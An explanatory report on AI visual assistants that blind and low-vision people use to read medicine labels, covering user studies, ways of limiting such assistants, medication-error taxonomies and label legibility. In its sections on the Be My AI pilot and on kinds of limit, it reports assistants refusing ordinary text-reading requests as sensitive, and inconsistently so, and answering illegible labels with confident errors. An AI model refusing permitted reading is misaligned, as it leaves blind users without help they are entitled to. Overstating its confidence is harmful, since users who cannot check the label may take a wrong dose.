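# Setting task limits for assistive AI where a misreading can injure someone

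## Why people ask an AI assistant to read a medicine label

A visual assistant is an app or device feature that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to describe camera images and answer questions about them. Blind and low-vision people use visual assistants to go through the post, match clothes, follow cooking instructions on packets and identify medicines. Misreading one digit on a medicine label can lead to an overdose.

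Suppose a blind woman who lives alone has two pharmacy bottles of the same size and shape. One holds the blood-pressure tablets she takes in the morning, and the other holds her sleeping tablets. She has knocked both off the shelf and no longer knows which is which. She photographs one, and the AI assistant on her phone reads out a drug name and a strength in milligrams. If the printed label gives a different name or strength, the answer is a misreading, meaning that it attributes to the label something that is not on it. She cannot detect the error from the sound of the answer or the feel of the bottle.

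### From photo to answer

Most visual assistants now run on a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and produces text. The user takes a photo, hears a description, and can then ask follow-up questions. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, built an app of this kind, VisionPal, and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024. The app first gave a one-sentence description. In 375 of 551 uses, the participant then asked a follow-up question, typically to get a detail that did not stand out in the photo or to hear a label word for word. Participants used these questions to identify medicines and confirm dosages.

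A user may want several pieces of information from one photo of a medicine label, such as the drug's name, its strength, the number of tablets to take, and the expiry date. Each piece is a subtask, and an assistant can get one right and another wrong.

Real exchanges are longer and clumsier than the outline suggests. For *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI, one of the most popular visual assistants. A typical conversation lasted three turns and the longest lasted 21. The answers were more than ten times as long as the questions, so someone who wants a single number has to listen for it in a long spoken answer.

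Taking the photo is often the hardest step. For *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users in the United States in March 2025 about how they identify packaged products. Most needed two or three photos, and nearly half said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. An assistant may detect that a photo is poor but give little help in fixing it. A Be My AI user told Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, that the app had reported her picture was blurry and instructed her to get the label into view, but she had no idea how to do that.

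### The tools in late 2026

The respondents in the survey by Garg and colleagues often used several tools, some made for blind people and some for everybody.

| Tool | What it is | Share of the 86 respondents who used it to identify products |
|---|---|---|
| Be My AI | Photo descriptions and questions inside the Be My Eyes app | 76.7% |
| Seeing AI | Microsoft's app for reading text and recognising products and scenes | 69.8% |
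| AI captions in a screen reader | Image descriptions in the software that speaks what is on a display | 51.2% |
| ChatGPT | General chatbot | 38.4% |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Smart glasses with a camera | 29.1% |
| Gemini | Google's general chatbot | 15.1% |
| Lookout | Google's accessibility app | 11.6% |

Be My AI is free, and Be My Eyes promotes it in *Be My AI* for "reading labels", with human support for harder requests. Seeing AI began with separate recognisers for text, colour and scenes, and Microsoft has since added a vision-language model.

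Google and Apple have meanwhile built the same functions into the phone's own software. TalkBack, the Android screen reader, has answered questions about images since May 2025, according to Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*. On 1 October 2026 Google introduced Guided Vision, a mode of its Gemini Live assistant that describes a live camera view and answers follow-up questions. It also gives spoken directions such as "pan right" or "tilt down" to help users frame the image. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) lists "reading tiny labels" first among Guided Vision's everyday uses. More than 1,000 testers from Aira, a service that connects blind people with trained human interpreters, helped develop Guided Vision.

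Apple (2026) announced similar additions in May, for release later in the year. Users of VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, would press a button, ask about what is in the viewfinder and ask follow-up questions in their own words. Magnifier, an app for people with low vision, would offer the same feature in a high-contrast display.

Smart glasses remove the need to hold a phone, which matters to someone with a bottle in one hand and its cap in the other. ScribeMe, an app for phones and Meta's glasses, gives a running commentary on what is in front of the user. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026) reported in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* that it has thousands of users across 140 countries.

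These are all general assistants that will accept a question about a pill bottle as readily as one about a shirt, and the chatbots have no particular reason to assume that the person asking cannot see the bottle.

### The Be My AI pilot

Be My AI was the first publicly available assistant of this type designed for blind people, and its trial showed early on what they would want from one. Be My Eyes already connected blind callers with sighted volunteers by video. In March 2023 it began testing a version that sent the user's photo to OpenAI's model GPT-4V instead. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the trial had nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers until early August and 16,000 by September, when they were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, or roughly three for every two users.

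Testers complained that the model made basic errors, sometimes with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence". One tester heard about a dish that was not on the menu. During the trial, errors became rarer and less severe, and the model got better at reading printed text. Be My Eyes still told users not to rely on the tool for prescriptions and kept an option to leave the AI session and reach a volunteer immediately.

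The testers also complained that the tool withheld too much. They wanted to know what people looked like, including those they met, relatives in photographs and themselves. OpenAI saw risks of privacy violations and bias in letting a model analyse faces. After what it called "many impassioned comments", it began designing a version that would describe a face without naming the person. This is an early case of a developer splitting a sensitive request into a part the assistant would answer and a part it would not. It also shows that users feel a limit as a loss, even when the developer has good reasons for it.

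### Privacy, independence and speed

Unless the bottle has a tactile or talking label, the usual alternative to an AI assistant is to ask another person, such as a relative, a neighbour or a volunteer on a video call. That person then learns what the medicine is and may guess what it is for.

McDonnall, in *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use and Thoughts About "Sighted" Assistance*, asked blind and low-vision people about AI and human assistance in 2023, when Be My AI was new. One respondent called the tool "another layer of dignity" because it let blind people do more anonymously what had normally required a sighted helper. Another used it for subjects they were uncomfortable raising with volunteers. But only 2.6% of those who used remote assistance apps preferred AI help outright, while 28.2% mostly preferred a human and 69.2% said it depended on the task.

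The later survey by Garg and colleagues suggests that the choice between AI and a human depends on whether privacy or safety matters more. When personal privacy mattered most, 48 of the 86 respondents said they would mostly or always use only AI. "If I ask a human, someone will know," one of them wrote. When safety mattered most, 46 leaned towards a human. Since the two groups total 94, at least eight people belong to both. Their preferences conflict over a medicine label, which is private and dangerous to misread. Asked about medicine labels specifically, 39 respondents (45%) said they would mostly or always rely on AI, compared with 59 for food labels.

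Privacy also depends on what happens to the photo. More respondents turned to people than to AI when data security mattered most, because a company may store an image and share it widely. Models that run on the phone could ease that worry. Envision (2026), which makes a visual assistant, is working with Google and the chip designer Arm to describe scenes and answer visual questions on the phone.

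People value independence as well as privacy. Xie and colleagues interviewed a Be My AI user who liked follow-up questions because they let her work out what was in an image "independently", which she could not do before the app came out. People also ask an AI assistant because reaching a human helper can take time or cost money, and a dose may be due now.

About two thirds of the 551 diary entries that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues collected came from living spaces, mostly people's own homes. Sensitive material, such as medical or financial information and people's faces, appeared in 91 entries, although the participants knew that researchers would see the photos. Such material may well appear more often when no researchers are looking.

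People who ask an AI to read a label may not rely on the answer, that is, act on it without checking it independently. VisionPal's survey covered how far participants trusted an answer and what they had wanted to know, but not what they did next. The diaries are good evidence that people ask an AI about dosages, but much weaker evidence of how many tablets anyone took as a result.

### Why a wrong answer is hard to notice

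A sighted person who doubts the AI's reading of a label can look at the bottle, but blind users "cannot independently confirm whether AI outputs are accurate" (*Beyond Being Accurate*, 2026). Some aids that developers build for checking a model, such as heatmaps laid over the image, are themselves visual.

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people and found a good deal of skill in other ways of checking. One participant recognised "dot corn" in a web address as "dot com", and another could tell tinned beans from tinned tomatoes by shaking the can. Others felt the packaging, compared two apps, or asked a sighted person in passing.

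Most of these checks work badly on the two bottles. Context reveals a mistake only when the wrong answer is implausible, and "200 mg" is as plausible as "100 mg", a confusion that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give as an example of the subtle errors in their data. Touch and sound help if the tablets differ enough, but two strengths of one drug may not. A second app can give a different answer without showing which is right. One person whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed heard the same object described as a clock and as a hat, and was left unsure whether it was either. A sighted helper would be able to tell the bottles apart, but the user would lose the privacy that led them to use the phone.

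Some people discover the mistake, but late. One respondent in Garg and colleagues' study became suspicious because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and rang the pharmacy. Another was luckier and heard the name of a medicine they knew they had never had.

Users can also keep trusting an assistant because they don't notice its errors. VisionPal's users rated its answers 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average. Their low ratings typically followed wrong answers that they could check on the spot, as when the app found no mould on a piece of cheese and a friend saw some. A misread dosage that nobody noticed would not have lowered the rating. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of accurate answers, which is sensible but makes a rare error easier to miss.

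### Three kinds of limit

A developer can try to keep the woman with the two bottles from acting on a misreading in several ways. A usage restriction is a statement in terms, notices or instructions that people must not use the tool, or rely on it, for a given task. It doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, so she can still photograph the bottle and get an answer, and it protects her only if she knows about it and complies. With a task-specific refusal, the assistant declines a defined kind of request but answers others. It might tell her that the object is a pharmacy bottle but decline to read the strength. A verification prompt is a message or required step that asks her to check the answer before she acts on it, which works only if there is a check she can do without sight.

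An assistant abstains when it declines to answer because the evidence is too weak, whatever the subject, so it should abstain on a blurred cereal box as well as a blurred pill bottle. In practice, abstention is easy to confuse with refusal. VisionPal declined 28 requests to read text, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues count them all as abstentions, but the model declined most of them because it classed the content as sensitive. Those are closer to refusals, and they were inconsistent. The app read out one participant's salary letter in full but would not read similar details from another's post. When text was actually illegible, the app tended to answer anyway and sound confident.

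Any of these limits makes the assistant less useful, and refusing to read medicine labels at all would most hurt people who have nobody else to ask. A developer therefore has to decide which subtasks are dangerous enough to need a limit, since most of what people ask a visual assistant could do them little harm. The developer also has to decide which limits would change what people do with the medicine.

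## How medication errors are classified and which ones cause harm

Medication safety specialists have sorted errors by type and by harm since the 1990s. A developer can use their categories to list what may go wrong when someone acts on a misread label, and records of real errors to see which of those events put people in hospital.

The usual scheme for classifying medication errors in the United States comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). The United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for drugs, convened NCC MERP in 1995, and the council's founding members included the Food and Drug Administration and the American Medical Association. NCC MERP's *25 Years of Building Medication Safety* (2020) defines a medication error as a preventable event that may lead to inappropriate use of a medicine, or to harm, while the medicine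 is "in the control of the healthcare professional, patient, or consumer". The definition therefore covers errors by a patient alone at home as well as by a nurse on a ward, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### Types of error

The council released its taxonomy in 1999. Its eight parts cover the patient, the product, the causes and so on, and one of the most heavily used is the type of error. Boxley, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023), in *A text mining approach to categorize patient safety event reports*, count 14 types:

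- wrong drug
- wrong strength or concentration, such as a 10 mg capsule in place of a 20 mg one
- improper dose, meaning too much, too little or an extra dose
- dose omission
- wrong time
- wrong duration
- wrong rate, as when a drip runs too fast
- wrong dosage form, such as granules in place of a syrup
- wrong technique
- wrong route, such as swallowing a medicine meant for the skin
- wrong patient
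- monitoring error, such as missing an allergy or a clash between two drugs
- deteriorated drug, which includes expired medicines
- other

The classification has no separate type for wrong frequency. Taking a weekly tablet every day counts as an improper dose error, because the extra tablets add up to an overdose. The adapted scheme in *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*, from a Chinese women's and children's hospital, does list wrong frequency separately.

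The types also overlap. Boxley and colleagues worked with 3,861 reports from ten US hospitals and had to merge the 14 types into eight, because staff often wrote too little to separate similar ones. Even then, 65% of the 1,159 reports they set aside for testing belonged to two or more types. A single misreading can cause more than one type of error. If the woman with the two bottles takes a sleeping tablet in the morning because her phone identified it as a blood-pressure tablet, she has taken the wrong drug and omitted a dose of the right one.

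### The harm index

NCC MERP grades the outcome of an error separately, on an index from A to I. Harm here means impaired physical, emotional or psychological function, damage to the structure of the body, or pain. The grouping in the last column comes from NCC MERP (2022).

| Category | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error | No error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
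| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | Error, no harm |
| E | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that needed treatment | Error, harm |
| F | The error may have contributed to temporary harm and a new or longer hospital stay | Error, harm |
| G | The error may have contributed to permanent harm | Error, harm |
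| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive, such as resuscitation | Error, harm |
| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death | Error, death |

A flowchart from NCC MERP turns the index into a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the sleeping tablet makes the woman drowsy, she falls on the stairs, and she spends two nights in hospital before recovering fully. An error occurred, which rules out category A, and it reached her, which rules out B. She did not die, which rules out category I, but she was harmed, which rules out C and D. She did not need treatment to stay alive, which rules out H, and the harm was not permanent, which rules out G. The hospital stay makes the error an F rather than an E.

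If she had gone back to bed and slept the tablet off, a reviewer might have chosen C. The grade would have been B if she had felt that the tablet was the wrong shape and put it back. The phone's misreading is identical in all three cases. A grade on this index therefore reflects the drug, the person and a good deal of luck as well as the error. A developer whose incident log contains nothing worse than C may have been lucky so far.

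Reviewers also disagree about the grades. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), researchers invited users of a hospital error-reporting system to grade 27 scenarios. Agreement reached a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged similar categories, leaving six. A developer with few incidents to grade might do better with the six-category version.

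### Mistakes, slips and lapses

Robin Ferner and Jeffrey Aronson, two British clinical pharmacologists, classify errors by what went wrong in the person's thinking or action. Their paper *Clarification of terminology in medication errors* defines a medication error as a failure in the treatment process that harms the patient or could do so. The European Medicines Agency later adopted the definition and added the word "unintended". Aronson's *When I use a word . . . MARKing and preventing medication errors* (2016) explains that "failure" means the process fell below a standard it could have attained. By this definition, an assistant that answers despite a hopelessly blurred label has failed, because it could have abstained, but being unable to read the label is not itself a failure.

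They mainly divide errors into mistakes, which are errors in planning an action, and slips or lapses, which are errors in carrying out a good plan. Mistakes can be knowledge-based or rule-based. The woman makes a knowledge-based mistake when she believes the phone and takes the tablet, because her plan was sensible but relied on false information. A rule-based mistake comes from following a bad rule or applying a good rule in the wrong situation. One such rule is "The app has been right every time, so I needn't check", and the VisionPal user who gradually stopped cross-checking had adopted something close to it.

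In a slip, the person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly. For example, the phone reads both bottles correctly, but the user puts them down to fetch a glass of water and then picks up the wrong one. In a memory lapse, the user might take the right tablet, forget having taken it, and take another an hour later.

These distinctions matter to a developer because the remedies differ. A person acting on a misreading is usually carrying out her plan correctly, so she needs the correct fact from another source, not a reminder to take care. A question such as "Have you already taken this today?" might catch a lapse, but it would not correct a false drug name. A more accurate model would not prevent a slip, because the reading was already correct.

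NCC MERP's type code would be "wrong drug" for both the misreading and the slip, so a developer who looked only at that code could work on improving text recognition when the problem was two identical bottles. But Ferner and Aronson's psychological classification does not grade harm or separate a misread strength from a misread expiry date. An investigator needs the NCC MERP scheme to establish what reached the patient and how much harm it caused, and the psychological one to work out where to intervene.

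### Errors at home

Most research on medication errors comes from hospitals, but people use visual assistants mainly at home. The best figures on errors at home come from the National Poison Data System, which collects records of calls to US poison centres.

In *Non–health care facility medication errors resulting in serious medical outcomes*, Hodges, Spiller and Casavant (2018) studied unintentional errors that happened outside health facilities between 2000 and 2012. They included only errors with at least a moderate medical effect, meaning symptoms more pronounced or prolonged than minor ones. They found 67,603 cases, or 1.73 a year for every 100,000 people, and the yearly rate doubled over the period. Most cases had moderate effects. About 0.6% of the people died, a total of 414 according to AARP, the organisation for older Americans.

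The most common errors were taking or giving the wrong medicine or the wrong dose, and taking a medicine twice. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Study Finds Rate of Medication Errors Resulting in Serious Medical Outcomes Rising* (2017) also reports that heart and circulation drugs accounted for 21% of cases, painkillers for 12% and hormone medicines for 11%. Heart drugs and painkillers together accounted for 66% of the deaths. Patient Safety Solutions' *Medication Errors Outside of Healthcare Facilities* (2017) reports that 10.9% of the errors among children under six were tenfold dosing errors, the size of error that a missed decimal point or an extra zero produces.

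A newer study from the same hospital's research institute, *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission* (Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues, 2026), extends the record to 2024. The researchers selected cases in which the patient was admitted to hospital, whatever the outcome, and found 115,071 since 2000. About 96% of the errors happened in a residence. Critical care units admitted 39% of the patients, and 745 people died. The yearly rate of admissions rose from 7 to 21 per million people. It reached 55 per million among people over 69, who are also more likely to have poor sight.

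The most common scenarios were an incorrect dose not covered by a more specific dose code (23.6%), the wrong medicine (16.7%), the same medicine twice (13.9%) and someone else's medicine (11.2%). A misread label could lead to the first, second or fourth of these, which together make up about half of the admissions. It is unlikely to explain a double dose taken because someone forgot the first.

Deaths follow a different pattern, with 228 from incorrect doses and 51 from wrong medicines. That is roughly one death per 120 admissions for incorrect doses and one per 380 for wrong medicines. The two groups may involve different drugs, so these rates don't establish that misreading a dose is three times as dangerous as misreading a name. Still, they give developers no reason to treat reading the dose correctly as less important than reading the drug name correctly.

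Painkillers caused 18% of the admissions but 41% of the deaths. Heart and circulation drugs caused 25% of the admissions and 30% of the deaths. Antidepressants were the third most common class among admissions but were not among the top five for deaths. Another 29 people died after taking more than one product with the same ingredient. Someone who asks an assistant to read only the brand names of two cold remedies could make this error even if the assistant reads both names correctly.

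Even a drug's class is a rather coarse guide to its danger. Kamboj, Spiller and colleagues (2017), in *Non–Health Care Facility Cardiovascular Medication Errors in the United States*, counted 278,444 home errors with heart and circulation drugs over 13 years and 114 deaths. Of those deaths, 77% involved cardiac glycosides, such as digoxin, or calcium antagonists, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and angina. An assistant that can identify a bottle's contents only as "a heart medicine" therefore has too little information to judge the danger.

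How long an error continues also matters. Nuguri and colleagues found life-threatening or disabling effects in 12.6% of cases in which exposure to the drug lasted more than eight hours, compared with 5.9% of shorter exposures. If an assistant misreads the label on a new bottle and the user relies on that answer without asking again, they may take the wrong dose repeatedly for a fortnight.

### What the reports leave out

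Poison centres record only reported errors, and a person who never realises that a label was misread has no reason to call. Callers' accounts may be wrong, and staff cannot fully verify them. For 311 of the 745 deaths, reviewers could not say how much the error had contributed. A hospital may also admit someone as a precaution or because they have no one to look after them at home.

The records also omit the doses that people took correctly, so they cannot be used to calculate the risk of an error per dose or per label read. Population rates do not solve this problem, because the number of errors per million people can double when twice as many people take a drug, even if nobody becomes more careless. NCC MERP opposes using error rates even to compare hospitals, because hospitals differ in their patients, their definitions and their willingness to report.

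Most reported medication errors do little harm. Nuguri and colleagues cite 361,402 errors reported to US poison centres in 2024, 46 of them fatal. A small number of drugs and doses account for much of the serious harm, so the average risk is a poor guide for a developer.

### High-alert medicines

A high-alert medicine carries a raised risk of serious harm when someone uses it in error, though errors with it are not necessarily more common. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, keeps separate lists of these medicines for hospitals, long-term care, and community settings such as pharmacies and homes. The community list includes insulin, opioids, anticoagulants, and methotrexate used for conditions other than cancer.

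Insulin has a small margin for error because doses are small and a little too much can lower blood sugar dangerously. Many people with diabetes keep two pens, one of slow-acting insulin and one of fast-acting, and injecting the right number of units from the wrong pen can make them lose consciousness. *Therapeutic errors involving diabetes medications reported to United States poison centers* covers 157,623 errors made at home from 2000 to 2021. Insulin accounted for 47% of the errors and 66% of the serious outcomes, but almost half of the insulin errors had no effect.

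The deaths in that study are a reason not to rely on a drug's general reputation. Only two of the 17 involved insulin. Ten involved metformin, a common diabetes tablet that accounted for under 7% of the serious outcomes, and all ten patients had acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. Repeatedly taking too much of a medicine can kill even when one wrong tablet would do little harm, and ten of the 17 deaths followed exposure over more than eight hours.

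Opioids can stop a person's breathing. Oral morphine solution comes in several concentrations, including 10 mg and 100 mg per 5 ml. If an assistant misreads the 100 mg label as 10 mg, a user who measures out 5 ml for a 10 mg dose swallows ten times the intended dose. The same error with vitamin C would probably go unnoticed.

Anticoagulants prevent clots, and an overdose can cause internal bleeding. The anticoagulant warfarin comes in tablets of many strengths, which patients often combine to make up a dose that their doctor adjusts after blood tests. Someone who believes that a 5 mg tablet contains 1 mg may take five. The bleeding can begin days later, and the patient and doctor may not connect it to the misreading. According to Patient Safety Solutions, anticoagulants were among the drug classes with the highest proportion of hospital admissions in the study by Hodges and colleagues.

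Misreading "weekly" as "daily" can make an ordinary dose of methotrexate harmful. Doctors prescribe low weekly doses of the drug for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis. *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* describes a patient who developed mouth sores and a blistering rash after taking an ordinary 15 mg dose five days in a row. The drug and tablet strength were correct, but the doses were too frequent. *Methotrexate Pneumonitis After a Low-Dose Medication Error* (Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a 68-year-old woman who misunderstood the directions and took the drug daily, which damaged her liver, blood and lungs.

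Small repeated doses of methotrexate can be more dangerous than a single large one, partly because the body absorbs a smaller share of a large dose. It absorbs about 90% of a low oral dose but only 10% to 20% of a very high one, according to *Mucocutaneous Adverse Effects of Methotrexate Toxicity*. The drug also damages tissues whose cells divide quickly, such as bone marrow and the lining of the mouth.

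Case reports cannot establish how common this is. *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* cites a count of 173 methotrexate errors in four Danish registers. Nearly two thirds caused harm, and nine people died. In 31% of the cases, the patient had wrongly taken the drug every day. In *Comparison of two doses of leucovorin in severe low-dose methotrexate toxicity*, a trial of an antidote, most of the patients had also taken methotrexate daily, and many of them died.

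Doctors often prescribe the vitamin folic acid to reduce methotrexate's side effects. If an assistant misreads "once a week" as "once a day" on the folic acid label, the patient takes some extra vitamin, but the same mistake with the methotrexate can destroy her bone marrow. The assistant can't distinguish these cases from the directions alone, so it has to identify the drug before it can judge what a misread frequency might do.

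A misread name can expose a patient to a dangerous drug that no one prescribed. *A Fatal Fate* describes a woman with anaemia who was prescribed methylcobalamin, a form of vitamin B12. Someone misread the prescription, and she received 200 mg of methotrexate, a far more dangerous drug with a similar-looking name. Checking only the prescribed drug would not have revealed the danger.

### From label to error

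Existing reporting codes are poorly suited to finding injuries from visual assistants. The posted version of NCC MERP's *Taxonomy of Medication Errors* is dated July 2001, more than 20 years before Be My AI. The most common poison-centre scenarios describe what the patient took but not the source of any false belief about the label. A poison centre would probably record a call about an AI misreading as an incorrect dose or a wrong medicine, and mention the phone only in the notes, if at all.

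Developers can still use the NCC MERP types by working forwards from each subtask to the error that a misreading could cause. This is straightforward for most parts of a label, but strength needs some care. If the directions say "take one tablet", a misread strength does not change the number she takes. The misreading becomes dangerous when she has two strengths of one drug at home, or when she works out the number of tablets from the strength. The direction of the misreading matters too, since a strength read too low leads her to take too much.

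The examples below assume the user acts on the answer. Ranking these subtasks is a separate matter for the developer, because the same row can be harmless for one medicine and fatal for another.

| Label field | Example misreading | NCC MERP error type | When it could injure someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name | Methylcobalamin for methotrexate | Wrong drug; often dose omission too | The bottle holds a high-alert medicine |
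| Strength | 1 mg for 5 mg | Wrong strength; improper dose | The user makes up a warfarin dose from several tablets |
| Dose | "Take 4" for "take 1" | Improper dose | The tablets contain an opioid |
| Frequency | "Once a day" for "once a week" | Improper dose | The drug is methotrexate |
| Route | "For the eye" for "for the ear" | Wrong route | The drops damage the eye |
| Expiry date | 2028 for 2025 | Deteriorated drug | An emergency medicine has lost its strength |
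| Warnings | "Take with aspirin" for "do not take with aspirin" | Monitoring error | The drug is an anticoagulant |
| Patient name | "Mary" for "Mark" | Wrong patient | Two people in one home keep their medicines together |

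## What makes a medicine label hard to read

To get a dose from a label, a reader has to make out the characters, find the right item among the other text, and understand the instruction. A visual assistant reads the label, finds the item, and often rewords the instruction, but the user still has to work out how many tablets or millilitres to take. Researchers have studied how each step fails on printed labels, mostly with sighted people.

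In *Safety Considerations for Container Labels and Carton Labeling Design* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cites a 2006 report's finding that labelling and packaging caused 33% of the medication errors reported to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, and 30% of the deaths.

### Making out the characters

Legibility is how easily a reader can make out the characters, whether or not the instruction makes sense. It depends first on type size. Printers measure type in points of about 0.35 mm, but the measurement includes room for tall letters and tails, so an "e" in 12-point Arial is only a little over 2 mm high.

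British guidance recommends at least 12 points for pharmacy labels. *ClereMed*, a pilot study of a screening tool for people who have trouble with medicine labels, reports that the United States Pharmacopeia suggests a size such as 11 points and Health Canada at least 10. For patients with low vision, the American Foundation for the Blind and others want pharmacies to offer labels in at least 18 points.

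The type on real medicine labels is often small. *Prescription Drug Labeling Medication Errors* describes a sample of 85 US prescription labels on which the instructions averaged 9.3 points, the drug name 8.9 and the warning stickers 6.5. The pharmacy's name or logo averaged 13.6 points and was the most prominent item on 84% of the labels.

Latham, Waller and Schaitel (2011), in *Do best practice guidelines improve the legibility of pharmacy labels*, tested how much a better design helps. They collected 24 labels from six pharmacy chains, and none fully met the British guidelines. They then made a typical label, one that followed the guidelines and one in large print, and asked 20 people with normal sight to read them with and without simulated visual impairment. At the more severe level of impairment, participants had to be 6 metres away to read letters that someone with standard vision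 can read from 29 metres. Only 20% could read enough of the typical label to take the medicine properly, compared with 65% for the guideline label and 80% for the large-print label.

The design made little difference to people with unimpaired vision, so a pharmacist who checks a label at the counter may not notice that a customer will struggle to read it. But a simulation cannot reproduce every kind of sight loss, or the skill people develop over years of living with it.

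A Canadian study that included people with low vision found a smaller benefit. It compared labels from 12 pharmacies with prototypes that followed print guidelines. Patients read the prototypes three to eight seconds faster, and those with vision loss read them about ten seconds faster, according to the University of Waterloo's *Recommended labelling improves readability of prescriptions*. The prototypes did not measurably improve accuracy. One fault of the pharmacies' labels was printing the instructions entirely in capitals, which people with poor sight find harder to read.

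A label can be hard to read even when its print is large. FDA warns manufacturers against thin or condensed letters, cramped lines and weak contrast, such as pale yellow on white. Glare from a lamp or window can hide text on a glossy surface. On a clear syringe or ampoule, print on the far side can show through behind print on the near side. A round bottle hides the end of a long line, so FDA recommends placing text where people can read it without turning the container. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) describes experiments in which people read white labels faster and more accurately than print on glass or on clear labels. The same problems affect a camera, and framing a photo without seeing it is also difficult.

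Pharmacies add their own stickers, which can cover the manufacturer's print or leave two sets of directions on one box. In the sample of 85 labels, different pharmacies used different warnings, and independent pharmacies were less likely to use warning stickers at all. An assistant that finds no warning on a bottle therefore cannot conclude that the medicine needs none.

Few rules govern how a label looks. The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and it is written for drug manufacturers, not the pharmacies that print labels for individual patients. Ontario regulations specify what a prescription label must contain but not how it should look, according to the University of Waterloo's *Most prescription labels fail to meet guidelines, risking dosage errors*.

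### Finding the right item

A reader can make out every character on a label and still pick the wrong number. A box might list "100 mg" as the strength and "100 tablets" as the quantity, and the FDA has seen dosing errors in which people mistook one for the other. The FDA recommends making the quantity less prominent than the strength and keeping the two apart.

Two correct items on a label can also combine into a false instruction. Suppose a box reads "20 mg", the strength of each tablet, with "once daily" directly below it, but the patient's dose is two tablets (40 mg) once a day. A reader may think the two lines mean 20 mg once a day. An assistant makes the same error if it answers "How much do I take?" by joining the strength to the frequency.

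To know how much drug a liquid medicine contains, a reader needs both its concentration and its volume. A small vial for injection may contain 10 mL at a concentration of 10 mg per mL, or 100 mg in all. The FDA received reports of overdoses in which people noticed the concentration, missed the volume and gave the whole vial. With this vial, someone who needed 10 mg would receive ten times that amount. The FDA now wants labels to show the total amount first and the concentration in brackets below it, as in "500 mg/10 mL (50 mg/mL)".

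FDA's advice is different for insulin. It generally recommends showing only the concentration, such as 100 units per ml, because people rarely use the whole container at once and the total could mislead them. An assistant therefore can't follow one rule about which figure to read first. It has to state whether a number refers to one millilitre, one tablet or the whole pack. For example, if it reads only "100 mg" from a card of three 100 mg tablets, someone could think that is the total for the card and swallow all three.

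### Names that look or sound alike

Safety specialists call two drug names a look-alike, sound-alike pair when their similarity may cause someone to use the wrong drug. Edit distance, a simple measure of how alike two names look, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other.

The antibiotic names cefotaxime and cefuroxime both begin with "cef" and end with "xime", and differ only in the three letters between, "ota" and "uro". Turning one name into the other takes at least three single-letter edits, so their edit distance is 3. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score that can be compared across pairs of different lengths. Both names have ten letters, so their similarity is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7, where 1 means identical.

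The score is low for some dangerous pairs. Methylcobalamin and methotrexate, the names confused in the poisoning of the woman with anaemia, are ten edits apart and score only 0.33. They share their first four letters, which may matter more to someone who glances at a name and fills in the rest. Edit distance also doesn't measure similarity in sound or the harm a mix-up would do. For example, the strengths "10 mg" and "100 mg" are one edit apart despite the tenfold difference in dose.

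Tall man lettering capitalizes the part that differs between similar drug names, as in cefOTAXime and cefUROXime. Of the 16 studies Larmené-Beld and colleagues reviewed, 11 tested it. Most of the experiments that measured error rates found fewer errors with the capitals. In one, 20 people looked for a drug among mock packs and made errors 3% of the time with tall man names, compared with 7.8% with lowercase ones.

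The capitals in tall man lettering may work just by making letters easier to see. When 144 healthcare professionals compared confusable names, the error rate was 22% for names in lowercase, 16% with one form of tall man lettering, and also 16% for names entirely in capitals. Among 40 engineering students, tall man lettering cut errors from 24.2% to 8%, and bold type cut them to 5.1%.

The one hospital study of tall man lettering and error rates covered nearly 1.7 million admissions and found no significant reduction in errors. It is weak evidence against the lettering, because the researchers did not know whether or when each hospital had adopted it. Training may also matter, since in one experiment people responded faster to tall man names only when they knew what the capitals were for.

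Reading a name aloud removes the capitals and can make names that look different on paper hard to tell apart. An assistant could spell out the part that differs, but none of the 16 studies tested a spoken equivalent of tall man lettering.

Professional knowledge may help people tell similar drug names apart. *Differences in recognition of similar medication names between pharmacists and nurses* reports that nurses had an error rate of 20.9% when names were similar and 8.8% when they were not, while pharmacists' rates did not differ significantly. The nurses' rates are based on only 15 errors, and the difference was marginally statistically significant. Patients at home usually know fewer drug names than either group.

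### Zeros, decimal points and units

Some ways of writing a dose make a large error easy. The examples below come from FDA.

| On the label | How someone may read it | Result | What FDA prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 mg | 40 mg | Ten times too high | 4 mg |
| .4 mg | 4 mg | Ten times too high | 0.4 mg |
| µg (microgram) | mg (milligram) | A thousand times too high | mcg |
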